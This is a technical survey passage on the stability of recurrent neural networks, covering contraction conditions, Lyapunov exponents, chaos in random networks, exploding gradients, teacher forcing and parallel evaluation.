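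Whether a network contracts can depend on the norm. The network $x_{k+1} = \tanh(Ax_k + u_k)$, where $A$ has rows $(0.5, 10)$ and $(0, 0.5)$, does not contract in the Euclidean norm, because $A$ can stretch a disturbance tenfold in one step. It does contract in the norm $\sqrt{x_1^2 + 200\,x_2^2}$, which weights an error in the second entry about 14 times as heavily as one in the first. Two trajectories may therefore move apart at first in Euclidean distance, by a factor of at most about 14, before they converge.

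Under a constant input, contraction implies global asymptotic stability with exponential convergence. The map that carries each state forward by one unit of time multiplies all distances by at most $e^{-c}$, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, and that point is an equilibrium. Under a periodic input, the same argument over one period gives a single periodic response that every trajectory approaches.

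Global asymptotic stability does not imply contraction, since the neuron with $w = 1$ is globally asymptotically stable but converges more slowly than any exponential. Sontag's system $\dot x = -x + (x^2+1)u$ contracts while $u = 0$ but escapes to infinity under $u = 1$, so a useful contraction proof has to cover every input. For the networks here this takes no extra work, because the input only shifts the activation's argument, and the slope bounds of $\tanh$ and ReLU hold everywhere.

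Contraction also limits the effect of errors. If an unmodelled disturbance of size at most $\varepsilon$ acts on a system with contraction rate $c$, the deviation it causes eventually stays below about $\varepsilon/c$. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses contraction to estimate states that can't be measured directly. Its observer is a copy of the model that runs alongside the real system and receives measurements from it. If the model is correct, the true state and the estimate are two trajectories of the same contracting system, so they converge.

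### From slopes to a matrix inequality

One firing-rate neuron, $\dot x = -x + \tanh(wx + u)$, shows where the slope of the activation comes in. Let $d$ be the difference between two trajectories. The two values of $\tanh$ differ by $s\,w\,d$ for some slope $s$ between 0 and 1, so

$$\dot d = -(1 - s w)\,d.$$

With $w = 0.5$, the difference shrinks at a rate of at least 0.5. With $w = -2$, the term $sw$ is never positive, so the rate is at least 1.

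The network with activation $\tanh$ and $w = -2$ contracts, but this can't be proved using only the fact that slopes lie in $[-1, 1]$. The activation $-\tanh$ satisfies the same bound, and with $w = -2$ it gives $\dot x = -x + \tanh(2x)$, a neuron with three equilibria. The proof must also use the fact that $\tanh$ never decreases, which excludes $-\tanh$.

In a larger network, each neuron has its own slope, and all the slopes change as the state moves. Gokhale and colleagues replace them with a quadratic inequality. Write $d$ for the difference between two states and $p$ for the difference between the corresponding activation outputs. Under slopes in $[0,1]$, each $p_i$ lies between 0 and $(Wd)_i$, which is the same as

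$$p_i\,\big((Wd)_i - p_i\big) \ge 0.$$

When the slopes lie in $[-1,1]$, we can only guarantee that $(Wd)_i^2 - p_i^2 \ge 0$. Multiplying each inequality by a positive number $q_i$ and adding them gives a single inequality, with the $q_i$ as adjustable weights on the diagonal of a matrix $Q$.

The proof for the firing-rate equation with slopes in $[0,1]$ then runs as follows.

1. The difference obeys $\dot d = -d + p$. Contraction at rate $c$ therefore requires $2d^\top P(-d + p) + 2c\,d^\top P d \le 0$.
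2. The slope bounds guarantee $2p^\top Q(Wd - p) \ge 0$.
3. If the sum of these two left-hand sides is at most zero for *all* vectors $d$ and $p$, then the first is at most zero whenever the second is nonnegative. This is the easy direction of a result called the S-lemma.
4. Collecting terms, the sum is at most zero for all $d$ and $p$ exactly when

$$\begin{pmatrix} -2(1-c)P & P + W^\top Q \\ P + QW & -2Q \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0,$$

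where $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue.

For given weights and a given rate, the unknowns $P$ and $Q$ enter linearly, so this is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which convex optimisation can check in polynomial time. A direct check would need one matrix inequality for each combination of extreme slopes, which is $2^n$ inequalities for $n$ neurons, or about $10^{30}$ for a hundred neurons. The LMI is faster to check because it is a stronger condition than contraction requires, so some contracting networks may fail it.

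### Which weights pass

The same steps give a condition for each combination of time and slope range. For the firing-rate network they are:

| Time | Slopes | Matrix that must be $\preceq 0$ | Single weights that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | $[-1,1]$ | $\begin{pmatrix} W^\top QW - \rho^2P & 0 \\ 0 & P - Q \end{pmatrix}$ | $-1 < w < 1$ |
| Discrete | $[0,1]$ | $\begin{pmatrix} -\rho^2P & W^\top Q \\ QW & P - 2Q \end{pmatrix}$ | $-1 < w < 1$ |
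| Continuous | $[-1,1]$ | $\begin{pmatrix} W^\top QW - 2(1-c)P & P \\ P & -Q \end{pmatrix}$ | $-1 < w < 1$ |
| Continuous | $[0,1]$ | $\begin{pmatrix} -2(1-c)P & P + W^\top Q \\ P + QW & -2Q \end{pmatrix}$ | $w < 1$ |

Four more conditions cover the Hopfield form, but they need no separate study because $W$ satisfies a firing-rate condition exactly when $W^\top$ satisfies the matching Hopfield condition.

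Any matrix that passes with slopes in $[-1,1]$ also passes with slopes in $[0,1]$. The two slope inequalities differ by a square:

$$2p^\top Q(Wd - p) = \big[(Wd)^\top Q(Wd) - p^\top Qp\big] - (Wd-p)^\top Q(Wd-p).$$

Replacing the bracket by the left-hand side subtracts something nonnegative from the sum in step 3, so the condition becomes easier to meet.

Likewise, a network that passes the test in discrete time also passes it in continuous time. If one discrete step shrinks distances by the factor $\rho$, then $\|p\|_P \le \rho\|d\|_P$. Since $2d^\top Pp \le \|d\|_P^2 + \|p\|_P^2$, the continuous system contracts at a rate of at least $(1-\rho^2)/2$. The converse fails for the weight $w = -2$, where the differential equation contracts but the discrete unit jumps back and forth forever.

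Gokhale and colleagues call their conditions sharp, meaning that nothing tighter follows from these slope inequalities and the S-lemma. For symmetric weights, the continuous condition with slopes in $[0,1]$ is also the best possible, because even a linear network fails to contract when the largest eigenvalue $\alpha$ of $W$ is at least 1. The condition holds whenever $\alpha < 1$, with rate $1 - \alpha$ if $\alpha$ is positive. The two-neuron memory with both weights equal to 2 has $\alpha = 2$, so it fails the condition, as any network with two memories must.

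### Two neurons that settle without contracting

For asymmetric weights, stability and contraction can come apart. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & a \\ -a & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a > 0,$$

in the firing-rate equation with $\tanh$. Neuron 2 excites neuron 1, and neuron 1 inhibits neuron 2 equally strongly.

The crudest test checks whether $W$ can lengthen a vector. Here $W$ multiplies every length by exactly $a$, so the test proves contraction for $a < 1$. The LMI proves it for every $a < 2$. With $P = I$ and $Q = qI$, the LMI reduces to $1 + q^2a^2 \le 4(1-c)q$. The largest possible $c$ is $1 - a/2$, reached at $q = 1/a$, and it is positive whenever $a < 2$.

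Yet with constant input, the network settles from every start no matter how large $a$ is. To see this for zero input, switch to the Hopfield variable $v = Wx$, which obeys $\dot v = -v + W\tanh v$, and take $V = \sum_i \log\cosh v_i$. Its derivative is

$$\dot V = -\sum_i v_i \tanh v_i + \tanh(v)^\top W \tanh(v).$$

The last term is zero because the contributions of the two neurons cancel. $V$ therefore decreases over time from every state except zero. Since $V$ also grows without bound as the state moves farther from zero, zero is globally asymptotically stable. A constant input moves the equilibrium, and the same argument works around the new one.

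The matrix $W - I$ in this example is diagonally Lyapunov stable, which means that some positive diagonal $Q$ makes $Q(W - I) + (W-I)^\top Q$ negative definite. Here $Q = I$ gives $-2I$ for every $a$. *RNNs of RNNs* (Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine, 2021) credits Kiyotoshi Matsuoka with a 1992 theorem that covers the case $Q = I$. If the symmetric part of $W$ has all its eigenvalues below 1 and the input is constant, the network has one globally asymptotically stable equilibrium. Setting $p = d$ in the sum of step 3 shows that passing the LMI implies diagonal stability. The remaining question is whether diagonal stability implies contraction.

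The LMI finds every case of contraction that a fixed quadratic norm can prove. Consider a state where neuron 1 is at its steepest point and neuron 2 has saturated, so that their slopes are 1 and nearly 0. Contraction there requires $P_{22} > (a^2/4)\,P_{11}$. Swapping the neurons gives $P_{11} > (a^2/4)\,P_{22}$. Both conditions can hold only if $a < 2$, which is the range the LMI covers. Kozachkov and colleagues give the counterexample for $a \ge 2$, and Gokhale and colleagues repeat it with $a = 4$. Gokhale and colleagues conclude that no fixed norm works, but their argument rules out only quadratic norms.

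At $a = 4$ the stronger conclusion is still true. Suppose the input saturates neuron 2 for 0.75 time units, holds both neurons at their steepest point for 0.08, saturates neuron 1 for 0.75, holds both at their steepest point for 0.08 again, and repeats. If two trajectories start with a small difference in the second entry, the difference between them grows by about 38% in each half of this cycle. Because the trajectories separate, no norm of their difference can shrink at a steady rate. With the best input timing, such growth is possible for $a$ above roughly 2.88. For $a$ between 2 and 2.88, a non-quadratic norm does contract.

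Kozachkov and colleagues left open whether diagonal stability still implies contraction in a metric that changes with the state. If the input may vary freely, the case $a = 4$ rules this out too, because the difference keeps growing while the state stays in a bounded region.

The example also shows why Jacobian eigenvalues with negative real parts at every state do not, in general, prove stability. If the two slopes are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the eigenvalues are $-1 \pm ia\sqrt{s_1s_2}$, with real part −1 at every state and under every input. But the eigenvalues describe each moment separately, and the input can switch between Jacobians so that each one amplifies the perturbation remaining from the last. Kozachkov and colleagues note that several machine-learning papers wrongly treated negative real parts everywhere as proof of stability.

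### How the conditions developed

Control engineers have long studied linear systems in feedback with a nonlinearity known only to lie within certain bounds. A proof of stability that holds for every nonlinearity within those bounds establishes absolute stability. *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Dissipativity* (Nguyen, 2012) traces the use of this idea for recurrent networks. Liang Jin and Madan Gupta treated single-layer networks without biases, which are learned constants added to each unit's input. In 2002 Nikita Barabanov and Danil Prokhorov extended the approach to networks with biases, which trained networks normally have and which move the equilibrium away from zero. Nguyen's 23 test problems include stable equilibria that the available criteria cannot prove stable.

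Those proofs compare the activation at each state with its value at one equilibrium, while a contraction proof compares any two states. In 1998, Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine developed a general theory that compares neighbouring trajectories and allows the measure of distance to vary with state and time.

A similar idea came from echo state networks, in which the recurrent weights are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the output layer, so it takes little computation. This can work only if the state depends on the recent input and the effect of the starting state fades. Herbert Jaeger named this the echo state property in 2001. A network of $\tanh$ units has the property if $W$ shortens every vector. According to Kozachkov and colleagues, Michael Buehner and Peter Young relaxed this requirement on $W$ in 2006 by weighting the units differently, as in the example with the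 factor 200.

Later work built the guarantee into the model. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN), due to Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, has the form

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + B_1w_k + B_2u_k, \qquad w_k = \sigma(C_1x_k + D_{11}w_k + D_{12}u_k),$$

up to biases. Because $w_k$ appears on both sides of the second equation, each step has to solve for it. As *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) explains, the LMI for contraction also guarantees that this equation has a solution. The class includes every stable linear system and all the contracting recurrent networks known when Revay and colleagues wrote.

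A REN is also easy to train. Revay and colleagues express its matrices through a list of free numbers, and every choice of those numbers gives a contracting network. Ordinary gradient descent can then run without checking a constraint. Gokhale and colleagues found a comparable formula for all the weights that pass their continuous-time condition with slopes in $[0,1]$:

$$W = Q^{-1/2}\big(2\sqrt{1-c}\,S - Q^{-1/2}P^{1/2}\big)P^{1/2},$$

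where $S$ is any matrix that lengthens no vector. For one neuron, with $r = \sqrt{P/Q}$, this becomes $w = 2\sqrt{1-c}\,sr - r^2$ with $s$ between −1 and 1. Its largest value is $1-c$, and it takes every smaller value as well.

### What enforced stability costs

A contracting network cannot hold two memories, and it also loses old inputs. If each step multiplies the difference between two states by 0.9, less than 0.003% of that difference remains after 100 steps. For a tenth of it to remain after 1,000 steps, the factor would have to be at least 0.9977.

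Miller and Hardt (2018) showed in *Stable Recurrent Models* that a contracting recurrent network is nearly equivalent to a network without recurrence. Suppose the state contracts by a factor $\lambda$ per step, and each input can move it by at most $b$. If the state starts at zero, its size never exceeds $b/(1-\lambda)$. Restarting from zero $k$ steps before the present therefore changes the current state by at most $\lambda^kb/(1-\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $b = 1$, the last 66 inputs determine the state to within 0.01. Miller and Hardt also proved that, under suitable conditions, gradient descent on the full model and on a model limited to recent inputs leads to nearly the same weights.

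They then measured how much a stability constraint reduces performance. They tuned and trained unconstrained networks on four tasks, and retrained them with the same settings under the constraint. For plain RNNs, they cut the singular values of $W$ to below 1 after every update.

| Task (measure) | RNN, free | RNN, stable | LSTM, free | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales (negative log-likelihood, lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
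| Labelling words in flight queries (F1, higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words (perplexity, lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters (bits per character, lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The constraint barely affected the plain RNNs' performance, but it raised the LSTMs' perplexity in language modelling by 18%. Part of that increase may come from the particular constraint used, a sufficient condition that Miller and Hardt call fairly restrictive.

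Miller and Hardt argue that the gap is illusory because the free LSTMs were already stable on real data. They searched for pairs of states that moved apart when the network read text from the dataset, and found that differences shrank over about 80 steps for the character model and 100 for the word model. This doesn't guarantee stability, because a search can miss the worst pair and other text might behave differently, but it suggests that the free models made little use of text much older than that. The language models of 2018 were also far from the strongest possible, so the result is weak evidence about how much memory helps on the task.

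Kozachkov and colleagues tried tasks that need longer memory, in which their network reads an image one pixel at a time and then classifies it. The network consists of small contracting networks joined by linear connections, and the connections in the two directions between each pair have opposite signs. These connections preserve contraction because their effects on distance cancel exactly, whereas in the two-neuron example saturation could weaken one connection but not the other.

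On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached 65.72%. That was a record for provably stable RNNs and above the 59.7% of an LSTM, but far below the 91.13% of S4, a model built around a linear recurrence. S4 had about 60 times as many parameters, so the gap can't be attributed to the stability constraint alone. The constraint improved accuracy in one control experiment, on handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, where accuracy fell from 96.7% to 47.0% when the connections between modules were left unconstrained.

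Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, isolates the cost with a target whose memory is known exactly. The correct output weights the input from $j$ steps ago by $j^{-\alpha}$, a power law. In a network that contracts by $\rho$ per step, the average linear influence of that input is at most a constant times $\rho^{j-1}$. For $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.9$, with the constant equal to 1, the target's weight at 100 steps is already more than 30 times what the network can supply. To reach a small mean squared error $\tau$, the network must satisfy

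$$-\log\rho \le C\,\tau^{1/(2\alpha-1)}\log(e/\tau).$$

With $\alpha = 1.5$, a hundredfold smaller error thus requires a margin $-\log\rho$ about ten times smaller, apart from the logarithm. The bound applies to networks with limited sensitivity to their inputs, and a $\rho$ close to 1 does not by itself ensure accuracy.

Song's experiments show that the length of the memory matters more than its mathematical form. A linear recurrent model with fixed $\rho$ left 0.0007% of the variance unexplained when the target decayed exponentially at the rate $\rho$, 1.1% when it decayed as a power law, and 4.5% when it decayed exponentially but more slowly than $\rho$. A larger state did not reduce the 4.5%. Letting $\rho$ approach 1 steadily improved this model on the power law, while a gated nonlinear network soon stopped improving.

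Contraction is less of a drawback when the input does not change. A deep equilibrium model outputs the resting state of a recurrent network, so it needs exactly one resting state for each image and no memory of earlier images. Gokhale and colleagues used their formula for $W$ in such a model, with a second network setting the free variables for each image. The comparison below is with monDEQ, an earlier equilibrium model that also guarantees a unique resting state.

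| Dataset | Gokhale and colleagues | monDEQ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.33%, 89,000 parameters | 99.1%, 84,000 parameters |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.27%, 134,000 parameters | 74.0%, 172,000 parameters |
| CIFAR-10 with altered copies of the training images | 82.30%, 134,000 parameters | 82.0%, 854,000 parameters |

Allowing a wider range of weight matrices and adapting them to each image evidently helps, though the experiment does not separate the two effects. It also doesn't include an unconstrained network of the same size, which would show how much the guarantee still reduces performance. Because the weights change with the image, the guarantee covers different starting states for one image but sets no single limit on how much the answer can change between two similar images.

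Some recent looped language models converge without any such constraint. These models pass their internal state through the same block of layers repeatedly before producing a word. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares models trained with a random number of loops, with a mean of 8 and a cap of 16. Those that reached a fixed point kept a consistent perplexity when run for more loops than in training, while the others deteriorated. Reaching a fixed point is weaker than contraction, which would require every starting state to lead to the same fixed point, and the convergence was observed only on the inputs tested.

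## Lyapunov exponents, chaos and training gradients

A network that fails every contraction test may still behave stably on the inputs it receives in practice, as Miller and Hardt's unconstrained LSTMs did. Lyapunov exponents measure this behaviour as the average exponential rate at which a small perturbation grows or shrinks along a trajectory. Nearby trajectories merge if the largest exponent is negative and separate if it is positive. If they separate while the state stays bounded and never settles into a repeating pattern, the motion is chaotic, and two almost identical starting states soon lead to unrelated ones.

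### Measuring the exponents

Let $J_k$ be the Jacobian of step $k$, the matrix that turns a small change in $x_{k-1}$ into the resulting change in $x_k$. Over $T$ steps, the changes multiply, so the largest exponent is

$$\lambda_1 = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac1T \log \big\| J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_1 \big\|.$$

A network with $N$ state variables has $N$ Lyapunov exponents, $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_N$, which form its Lyapunov spectrum. Lengths typically grow at the rate $\lambda_1$, areas at the rate $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$, and so on for higher-dimensional volumes.

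Multiplying the matrices directly does not work on a computer. The entries overflow or vanish, and every column turns towards the fastest-growing direction, which hides the other exponents. The standard algorithm, for which Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, give pseudocode, avoids both problems:

1. Run the network until its state has reached the attractor, and discard this part.
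2. Take $N$ perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of a matrix $Q$.
3. Advance the state by one step, compute the Jacobian $J$ and form $JQ$.
4. Split $JQ$ by a QR decomposition into a new matrix $Q$ with perpendicular unit columns and an upper triangular matrix $R$ with a positive diagonal. The entry $R_{ii}$ is the factor by which direction $i$ has stretched, leaving out any part that lies along the earlier directions.
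5. Add $\log R_{ii}$ to a running total for each $i$, and return to step 3. At the end, divide each total by the elapsed time.

For networks with inputs, Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, average the exponents over several sampled input sequences. They also note that the QR step, which takes the most computation, doesn't have to be done after every update. If it is done too rarely, rounding errors make the most negative exponents inaccurate first.

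From any nonzero start, the single discrete unit $x_{k+1} = \tanh(-2x_k)$ ends up alternating between about 0.96 and −0.96. Its slope at both points is −0.17, so the Lyapunov exponent is $\log 0.17 \approx -1.8$ per step. If the unit starts at exactly zero, which would never happen with a random start, it stays there. The slope at zero is −2, so the exponent is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

The exponent can also depend on the input. For the pair of neurons from the last section that excite and inhibit each other with strength $a = 4$, the largest exponent is −1 with no input. Under the switching input that saturates each neuron in turn, a perturbation grows by 38% every 0.83 time units, so the exponent is about +0.39.

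A Lyapunov exponent is measured along sampled trajectories and inputs and proves nothing about others, whereas a Lyapunov function satisfies an inequality at every state in some region, so it covers trajectories that nobody has simulated. An exponent is also a long-run average. The linear update with rows $(0.5, 10)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ has two exponents of −0.69, yet its first step can stretch a perturbation tenfold. Exponents also describe only very small perturbations. Both resting states of the two-neuron memory have negative exponents, but a large enough perturbation still moves the network from one memory to the other.

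### Chaos in large random networks

In 1988 the physicists Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers studied the Hopfield form with $N$ $\tanh$ units, no input, and weights drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $g/\sqrt N$. At the zero state, the Jacobian is $-I + W$. For large $N$ the eigenvalues of $W$ fill a disc of radius $g$, so zero is stable when $g < 1$ and unstable when $g > 1$. The physicists showed that in the limit of infinitely many units, the only stable solution when $g > 1$ is chaotic.

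Chaos is weak just above the threshold, where $\lambda_1 \approx (g-1)^2/2$ per time constant of the leak. At $g = 1.2$ this is 0.02, so a perturbation takes about 35 time constants to double.

The earlier theorems are of little use for these networks. The weights are not symmetric, so Hopfield's energy does not apply. The largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of $W$ is close to $\sqrt2\,g$, which exceeds Matsuoka's limit of 1 once $g$ passes about 0.71, although the network's activity still decays to zero for $g$ up to 1.

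Engelken and colleagues computed the full spectra. The units have no self-connections, so the diagonal entries of the Jacobian always sum to $-N$, and the average exponent is −1 whatever the value of $g$. Volumes in state space shrink as fast in a chaotic network as in a silent one. Chaos stretches a few directions while the rest contract, which confines the motion to an attractor of lower dimension than the state space. A standard estimate of this dimension is

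$$D = k + \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{|\lambda_{k+1}|},$$

where $k$ is the largest number of leading exponents whose sum is not negative. The Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection that serves as a standard test of chaos, have exponents of about 0.91, 0 and −14.57, so $D \approx 2.06$.

In the random networks, $D$ grew in proportion to $N$ but stayed below 10% of $N$ at every value of $g$. The activity of 1,000 chaotic units therefore occupies fewer than 100 dimensions. This is consistent with pairs of units showing no visible pattern, because the restriction involves many units at once.

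Engelken and colleagues also lengthened the time step at $g = 10$ until the differential equation became a discrete RNN. The largest Lyapunov exponent changed only moderately, but many more exponents became positive and the attractor dimension rose strongly. A differential equation and a discrete network with the same weights can therefore both be chaotic but differ greatly in how complex their activity is.

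A fluctuating input can suppress chaos. When Engelken and colleagues drove their networks with random noise, stronger noise lowered the largest exponent and eventually made it negative. Almost all starting states then converged to a single trajectory that depended only on the input. The noise pushes more units into saturation, where their slopes are almost zero, and reduces the correlation between successive Jacobians. In Sontag's example, the input had the opposite effect and destabilised a stable system.

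Brains have more very strong connections than a Gaussian distribution would produce. Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025), in *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, drew the weights of a discrete $\tanh$ network from Lévy distributions. The parameter $\alpha$ is 2 for a Gaussian, and smaller values give more extreme weights. Earlier theory had predicted that an infinite network with $\alpha < 2$ is chaotic at every gain $g$. Xie and colleagues found that activity in finite networks dies out below a critical gain, which decreases roughly as $1/(\log N)^{1/\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of units. For $\alpha = 1$, going from 100 to 10,000 units would roughly halve the critical gain.

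Above the critical gain, the largest exponent of a heavy-tailed network stays close to zero over a wider range of gains than that of a Gaussian network, and the attractor has fewer dimensions. The formula for the critical gain assumes new random weights at every step. In simulations with fixed weights, the transition was just as sharp, but the gain at which it occurred varied between networks, especially small ones. For $\alpha < 1$, the networks seemed to become stable again at large gains.

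### The same product carries the gradient

Backpropagation through time, the usual way to train an RNN, applies the chain rule across time steps instead of layers. For the error $L_t$ at step $t$ and the network's parameters $\theta$, it gives

$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{r \le t} \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial x_t}\,\big(J_t J_{t-1} \cdots J_{r+1}\big)\,\frac{\partial^+ x_r}{\partial \theta}.$$

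The last factor is the direct effect of $\theta$ on the state at step $r$, with the previous state held fixed. The factor in brackets is the same product of Jacobians that defines the largest exponent. If $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ per step, the product over 100 steps has a size of about $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, which is the exploding gradient problem. If $\lambda_1 = -0.1$, the size is about $1/22{,}000$, which is the vanishing gradient problem.

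In a chaotic network, a tiny change in the weights has a huge effect on distant outputs, so an exploding gradient is not a calculation error. But the gradient describes this effect only within a tiny neighbourhood of the current weights, and a training step of any useful size leaves that neighbourhood.

Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, turned the connection into theorems that cover plain RNNs, LSTMs and other common designs:

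- If the network converges to a stable equilibrium or a stable cycle, the product of Jacobians shrinks to zero exponentially, and the gradient stays bounded however long the sequence is.
- If it has a chaotic attractor, the product and the gradient grow without limit for almost every start in the basin.
- If the motion is quasi-periodic, like a sum of two oscillations whose periods never line up, the product may grow or shrink, but not exponentially.

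The bound for stable networks depends on the weights and can be very large. For example, the unit $x_{k+1} = \tanh(wx_k)$ has a positive equilibrium when $w > 1$. The derivative of that equilibrium with respect to $w$ is about 0.10 at $w = 2$ and about 87 at $w = 1.0001$. Training can therefore run into very large gradients without chaos, near weights where an equilibrium appears or disappears.

The theorems imply that a model that reproduces a chaotic system must have a positive Lyapunov exponent, so its gradients explode on long sequences. Keeping all exponents at or below zero prevents the explosion, but it also prevents the model from reproducing the system. The gates of an LSTM do not prevent the explosion, because the theorem applies to LSTMs as well. Mikhaeil and colleagues also tried clipping, which limits the size of the gradient before each update. It gave much worse models of the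 Lorenz system than the method they recommend, which changes the training procedure but not the network.

### Teacher forcing

That method is a form of teacher forcing, a technique from the late 1980s. During training, the network's state is overwritten with a value inferred from the data, which puts the trajectory back on track and cuts the chain of Jacobians. If this happens at every step, the network never has to carry information forward by itself. Mikhaeil and colleagues therefore force the state only once every $\tau$ steps, and suggest

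$$\tau = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda_1},$$

the time in which a small error doubles. One can estimate $\lambda_1$ from the data before training begins.

They judged each model by the shape of its attractor and by its power spectrum, because point-by-point forecasts of a chaotic system fail quickly even when the model is good. For an LSTM trained on the Lorenz system, an interval of 30 steps worked well, but 5 was too short and 200 was too long. For temperature records from a weather station in Jena, the best intervals also agreed with the formula. In a control experiment, they kept the same intervals but restarted each window from zero or from the network's own last state. This ruined the results, so the benefit comes from correcting the state and not only from shortening the product.

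Sparse forcing still lets gradients grow between corrections. Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, revived a softer version that Kenji Doya had proposed in 1992. At every step, it mixes the network's state $x$ with the data-inferred state $\bar x$:

$$\tilde x = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\bar x, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

By the chain rule, this multiplies each Jacobian by $1-\alpha$. Let $\sigma$ be the largest factor by which any Jacobian of the network can stretch a vector. With $\alpha = 1 - 1/\sigma$, no forced step can stretch a perturbation, so the gradient product cannot explode. For $\sigma = 1.25$, this gives $\alpha = 0.2$.

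Choosing the forcing for the worst case can make it too strong. If perturbations in that network grow on average by a factor of only $e^{0.1}$ per step, a forcing of 0.2 makes them shrink by about 12% per step instead. After 100 steps, less than 1/200,000 of the gradient remains, so the network cannot learn slow patterns.

An $\alpha$ slightly above $1 - 1/\sigma$ makes the forced network contracting, with the data as its input. It then works like the observer in the last section, which converges to the true state because measurements keep correcting it. After training, the forcing stops and the network can be chaotic again, as intended. But it now runs on its own outputs, which it did not have to do in training, a mismatch called exposure bias. *Position* (2026) recommends forcing as weakly as possible without letting trajectories diverge or gradients explode. Good short forecasts are not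 enough to show that training worked, since *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) notes that in chaotic systems they can occur alongside the wrong long-run behaviour.

### Running recurrent networks in parallel

The sign of the largest exponent also determines whether parallel hardware can speed up a nonlinear RNN. Normally each step depends on the result of the previous one, so the steps must run in order. The DEER method instead starts with an estimate of the whole trajectory and improves it by Newton's method. Each correction requires only a linear recurrence, which a parallel computer can solve in time proportional to $\log T$. The method is fast if it needs few corrections.

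*Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) explains why chaos slows parallel evaluation. Suppose a guessed trajectory obeys the update rule everywhere except at the first step, where it is off by $\varepsilon$. If $\lambda_1$ is positive, the final state is wrong by roughly $\varepsilon e^{\lambda_1 T}$, but the only measurable mismatch is the small one at the start, so the optimiser has almost no signal for correcting the error. If $\lambda_1$ is negative, a small mismatch means a small error. Under an assumption that limits how far growth can temporarily depart from its long-run rate, the paper proves that the optimisation problem stays well-conditioned at any sequence length when $\lambda_1 < 0$, and that its conditioning deteriorates exponentially with length when $\lambda_1 > 0$.

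In their experiments on random RNNs, the number of corrections DEER needed also rose sharply as the largest exponent passed zero. DEER needed 30,000 corrections for 30,000 time steps of the Lorenz system. It needed three for an observer of that system, and the observer's largest exponent was −6.28. On a modern graphics processor, DEER was about ten times faster than step-by-step evaluation for predictable networks and about ten times slower for chaotic ones.

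Teacher forcing makes the method usable on chaotic data because it keeps the network stable during training. Hess, Götz and Durstewitz (2026), in *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, combined the method with teacher forcing and trained up to 870 times faster than with sequential evaluation. This allowed them to train on sequences of nearly 100,000 steps, which improved the models substantially when the data contained slow processes.

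### Exponents of trained networks

A largest exponent just below zero lets a network keep information for a long time without amplifying errors, so one might expect networks with such an exponent to perform well. Vogt and colleagues tested this on LSTMs, including sixty that were trained to predict the next character in *War and Peace* with different learning rates and amounts of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Among these sixty, the networks whose largest exponent was closer to zero had lower errors. For networks that predicted human movement from motion-capture sensors, the average of all the exponents indicated performance better than the largest exponent did.

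The spectrum reached its general shape early in training, and computing it took only about 4% of total training time. Vogt and colleagues therefore suggest using it to identify promising networks early. The evidence for this is modest, since Vogt's later dissertation, *Interpretation and Optimization of Recurrent Neural Network Performance Through Lyapunov Exponents Methodology* (2023), describes the correlations between several such statistics and the error as moderate.

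The 2020 calculation of LSTM exponents follows only the hidden state and holds the cell state fixed in each derivative, so it leaves out the path designed to preserve information. Each estimate also covers just 100 steps on ten input sequences, which is short for a quantity defined as a limit over infinite time.

A network can perform well even when its largest Lyapunov exponent is positive. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) reports a largest exponent of 0.196 for a language model that applies attention repeatedly, so small perturbations double about every 3.5 iterations. The model's error on new text was close to that of GPT-2, a somewhat larger model without this recurrence. The same kind of measurement can be made across layers, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) found that training made every layer of two small language models more expansive.

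Laje and Buonomano (2012), in *Complexity without chaos*, used training to remove chaos from one particular response. They started with ten random networks of 800 units at $g = 1.8$, well inside the chaotic range. A 50-millisecond input pulse set off a complicated pattern of activity that diverged from trial to trial. They recorded two seconds of this pattern in a run without noise, then trained the recurrent weights to reproduce it from other starting states. Training was much easier than it would have been for a new pattern, because the network could already produce this one.

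| Activity measured | Largest exponent per second (mean of ten networks) |
|---|---|
| Trained pulse, before training | 7.12 |
| Trained pulse, after training, inside the two-second window | 0.05 |
| Trained pulse, after training, outside the window | 2.75 |
| A different pulse, before training | 7.29 |
| A different pulse, after training | 3.05 |

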